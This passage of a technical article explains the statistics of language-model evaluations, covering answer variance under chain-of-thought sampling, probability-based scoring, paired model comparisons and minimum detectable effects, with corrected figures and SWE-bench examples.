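where the sum runs over every chain the model could write. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) defines answer probabilities in the same way, as depending on both the question and one particular chain. Nobody can compute the whole sum. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 to the power 2,500 different chains of 500 tokens, and the evaluator would have to run the model on every chain with a non-negligible probability.

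Making the model answer directly would test a different ability. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested the model Qwen3-VL-8B on maths problems with pictures. It scored 63.6% when it answered directly and 70.4% when the prompt told it to reason first.

### Reading the probability after one chain

A cheaper idea is to sample one chain and then score q(r), the probability of the correct letter at that point, instead of letting the model draw a letter. The average of q(r) over many chains is x, so this score is unbiased. To see how much variance it removes, we can extend Miller's argument by applying the law of total variance within a single question:

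x(1 − x) = Var(q(r)) + E[q(r)(1 − q(r))]

The left side is the variance of an ordinary score of 0 or 1. On the right, Var(q(r)) comes from the choice of chain, and the other term comes from the final draw of a letter. Using q(r) as the score removes only the variance from the final draw. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) applies the same argument to training. It proves that an update based on the answer's probability after a sampled chain has no more variance than one based on a sampled answer.

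Suppose 70% of a model's chains reach the right answer and the other 30% reach a wrong one. The correct letter then has a probability of 0.99 after a right chain and 0.01 after a wrong one, so x is 0.696 and the variance of an ordinary score is 0.212. Drawing the final letter accounts for 0.0099 of that variance, or less than 5%. The rest comes from which chain the model writes, and averaging over more chains is the only way to reduce it.

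Real models do tend to be this sure of their answer by the end of a chain. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) cut chains off at several points, told the model to conclude, and sampled eight answers each time. The answers varied less when the cut came later, and they varied little at the end whether the final answer was right or wrong. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that a small Qwen model stayed uncertain for a long stretch, and then its uncertainty dropped suddenly.

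Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, compared seven models' direct answers on MMLU with their answers after reasoning. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen option for every model, and raised it more when the option was wrong. In one example, a model argued coherently for a wrong option and then gave it a probability of 94%. That left at most 6% for the correct letter, so the score from sampling the final letter had a variance of at most 0.06 × 0.94, or about 0.056.

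Welch and colleagues tested whether this confidence arises because the reasoning already contains the answer. They replaced every mention of the model's answer in its reasoning with a mask and recomputed the answer's probability. They then scored how well that probability ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. Masking the answer raised the score from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 the model achieved without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21.

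This overconfidence doesn't bias the average of q(r), but it makes a single q(r) almost as noisy as a single graded answer. Agreement between resampled answers was more informative. On the picture maths problems, a version of the model trained to reason scored 0.77 on the same scale when Welch and colleagues ranked its answers by agreement among ten samples, and 0.01 when they used the answer's probability. For chain-of-thought evals, Miller advises resampling, which means drawing a new chain for every answer. An evaluator who can see the final probabilities may as well average them instead of the graded answers, but should expect only a small gain.

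### Using the probabilities along the way

*Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses the probabilities at every token of a sampled text. The model already computes these to write the text, so keeping them requires no further calls to the model.

Re and colleagues' method needs a running forecast of the final score, which they call a potential. In an eval, this could be an estimate of the chance that an unfinished answer will turn out right. The final score equals the first forecast plus every later change in the forecast, including a last change to the actual score. Each change depends partly on which token the model happened to draw, so they replace it with the average change over all the tokens the model could have drawn, weighted by their probabilities.

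Suppose the forecast partway through a solution is 0.60. The next token is a plus sign with probability 0.8, which would raise the forecast to 0.70, or a minus sign with probability 0.2, which would lower it to 0.10. The average next forecast is 0.58, so the method records a change of −0.02 whichever sign the model draws, instead of +0.10 for a plus sign or −0.50 for a minus sign.

This averaging leaves the expected total unchanged, so even a bad forecast gives an unbiased estimate. A perfect forecast would always equal the true chance of success given the text so far. The average change would then be zero at every token, so every sample would give exactly the opening forecast and the estimate would have no variance. But the perfect opening forecast is x itself, so anyone who could compute it wouldn't need to sample.

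Practical forecasts only approximate this, and a poor one can increase the variance. Averaging makes each change less noisy but can also make the changes more correlated, so that their sum varies more. As a safeguard, Re and colleagues can blend the result with the ordinary estimate, using a weight fitted on separate samples.

Re and colleagues' test on watermark detection is the closest to an eval, because its outcome is also yes or no. The watermark makes a model favour a changing "green" half of its vocabulary, and a detector counts the green tokens. They estimated the chance that a text would trigger the detector by forecasting, at each point in the text, whether the remaining tokens would include enough green ones. The median reduction in variance was 36%, so about 2,560 samples gave the same precision as 4,000 without their method. The reduction was 44% when the chance of detection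 was between 0.1% and 50%, but only 3% when it was at least 99%.

For rare events, they estimated how often a small story-writing model produces texts at each level of a readability score. Forecasts learned from the samples cut the variance by a median of 12% compared with a method that already oversamples unusual texts. Averaging over the final token alone cut the variance by only 2.7% in the watermark test and 8% in the readability test. These small gains fit the derivation above, although the texts weren't chains of thought.

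Re and colleagues didn't test the method on benchmark accuracy. Their other applications were measuring model loss and divergence, and the frequencies of phrases. If the method cut answer variance by 36% in an eval with evenly spread difficulty, the total variance would fall by 24%, while a second answer to each question would cut it by a third but require twice as much sampling. A 24% reduction would be worthwhile, but a count of green tokens is much easier to predict from a partial response than the outcome of a half-finished proof. The method also needs the probabilities at every token, which several leading commercial models don't return. Resampling is still the practical choice for most chain-of-thought evals.

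### Comparing two models on the same questions

If two models' eval scores are independent, the variance of the difference between them is the sum of their variances. If the models answered the same questions, Miller recommends a paired comparison, which takes the difference in score on each question and computes the standard error from those differences.

Models tend to find the same questions hard, and subtracting removes the difficulty they share. It doesn't remove the luck in their answers, because model A's luck on a question is independent of model B's. With K answers from each model, the variance of the average difference is

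(ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K)/n

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the two models' answer variances. The paired question variance, ω² = Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2 Cov(x_A, x_B), measures how much the gap between the models' expected scores varies from question to question.

Suppose both models have evenly spread difficulty and their expected scores have a correlation of 0.5. Each question variance is 1/12 and the covariance is 1/24, so ω² is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12. Without pairing, the question variance would be 1/6, so pairing halves it. The answer variance remains 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3. With one answer per question, pairing cuts the total variance only from 1/2 to 5/12, and the answers account for four fifths of the remaining variance, compared with two thirds for a single model's score.

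The correlation here is between expected scores. The correlation between single graded answers is lower because random variation in the answers obscures part of the agreement. In this example, it would be (1/24)/(1/4), or about 0.17. An evaluator with only one answer per question would therefore underestimate how much pairing could help after resampling.

### The smallest difference an eval can detect

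Miller turns this variance into a minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that the eval will detect with a stated probability:

δ = (z_{α/2} + z_β) × √((ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K)/n)

The usual choices are a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detection, which make the two z values 1.96 and 0.84. An observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. A true difference of exactly that size would be detected only about half the time, because noise is as likely to shrink the observed difference as to enlarge it. A true difference 0.84 standard errors larger would be detected 80% of the time.

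Miller's example has 198 questions, evenly spread difficulty and a correlation of 0.5. He reports that going from one answer per question to ten reduces the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%. But he uses 1/9 for ω², following an earlier example that miscalculates 1/6 − 1/12. The correct value is 1/12, and 1/9 would require a correlation of 1/3. The table gives the corrected figures, along with those for an unpaired comparison.

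| Answers per question (K) | Unpaired (points) | Paired (points) | Paired, as printed by Miller (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.1 | 12.9 | 13.2 |
| 10 | 8.9 | 6.8 | 7.5 |
| no limit | 8.1 | 5.7 | not given |

The slip makes both pairing and resampling look less useful than they are. Drawing ten answers per question cuts the paired figure by 47%, compared with 43% in Miller's version. With one answer per question, pairing alone gains little more than a point.

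The same slip affects Miller's estimate of how many questions an eval needs. He calculates that detecting a 3-point difference between models takes 969 questions if there is no answer variance, and he suggests that new evals have at least 1,000. The corrected number is 727. However, an eval that samples one answer per question also has answer variance, and would need about 3,634 questions under the same assumptions. With ten answers per question, the number is about 1,018, so Miller's advice is about right for an evaluator who resamples that much.

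### Gains on real evals

Wang measured the effect of pairing and averaging on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of them, an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem needs an observed difference of about 11 points to be significant. Either pairing or averaging alone lowers this to about 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points. The minimum detectable effects at 80% power are about 1.4 times as large as these significance thresholds.

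On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, Wang had about 1,000 answers per problem from each model. In comparisons between different finished models, the standard error from the questions was typically less than half the standard error from the answers. It is exactly half in the example with a correlation of 0.5, so the example's convenient assumptions come close to real data in this case.

These gains are much larger than the ones Zhou and colleagues found for single models on LeetCode, where unlimited repeats would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. Pairing explains most of the contrast. If two models have equal variances and their expected scores have correlation ρ, pairing multiplies the ratio of answer variance to question variance by 1/(1 − ρ). If both models had the median LeetCode ratio of 0.34, a correlation of 0.9 would raise it to 3.4, and unlimited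 repeats would narrow the confidence interval for their difference by 52%.

The effect is most extreme in Wang's data for models from training runs. The models attempted two versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent tries to fix real software problems.

| Eval and quantity | Standard error, one answer per task (points) | Part due to the questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, one model's score | 2.2 | 1.8 |
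| SWE-bench Verified, paired difference | 1.9 | 0.22 |
| SWE-bench Pro, one model's score | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro, paired difference | 1.5 | 0.25 |

On SWE-bench Verified, sampling unlimited answers per question would cut the standard error of a single score by 18%, close to the LeetCode figure, and that of a paired difference by 88%. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.99 between the models' expected scores, which is plausible for closely related models. Miller's stopping rule therefore requires very different numbers of answers per question, K, for the same eval. K has to be far above 0.5 for a single score, which a few answers achieve, but far above 70 for a paired difference.

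Wang also compared two training runs that started from the same model, testing saved versions of each on SWE-bench Verified. Run B scored higher than run A throughout. Every version attempted the same 500 tasks, so a graph of the scores doesn't show the question variance, though B's lead looks convincing on it. A paired comparison gave a z-score (the difference divided by its standard error) of 1.7, below the 1.96 threshold. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive saved versions raised the z-score to 3.5. Wang estimates that the question error in this setting is about a sixth of the answer error, which predicts a rise to about 3.6.

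That result has two weaknesses. The five saved versions are slightly different models, so their average describes a stretch of training rather than one finished model. SWE-bench tasks also come in related groups, and the clustered correction, which Wang doesn't use, would widen the error bars.

Readers who have only published averages can't pair the scores, but Wang found a rule of thumb they can use instead. With one answer per question, the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the ordinary standard error of one model's score. For two models near 80% on 500 questions, that is √(0.16/500), or 1.8 points, so a gap of about 3.5 points would be significant. The unpaired formula would require 5 points. The rule fails on multiple-choice evals where the models are close to guessing.

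### Cautions about averaging

Subtracting the leftover answer variance from a pilot's estimate matters even more in a paired comparison, because ω² can be very small. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, five answers per question leave an answer variance of 1/15, and failing to subtract it would overestimate ω² by 80%. On MATH500 with five answers, Wang found a typical error of about 70% without the correction, even with 2,000 resampled questions. More questions don't help, because each has the same bias.

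Averaging many answers per question can also make trivial differences statistically significant. If model B's chance of success is higher than model A's by the same tiny amount on every question, evaluators can detect the difference by sampling enough answers. They therefore have to decide separately how large a difference they care about.

Wang recommends averaging for most controlled experiments on changes such as model architecture or training method, provided the change isn't aimed at the eval itself. Averaging is less suitable when a change mainly makes answers more or less varied, as in the earlier example where a majority vote would have achieved most of the apparent improvement. Wang gives another case in which the average favours the wrong model. Model A has a 10% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while model B always solves half the problems and never solves the rest.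 B therefore averages 50% and A averages 10%. But if a program can check the answers, as with formal proofs, A will solve every problem given enough attempts, while B will still solve only half.
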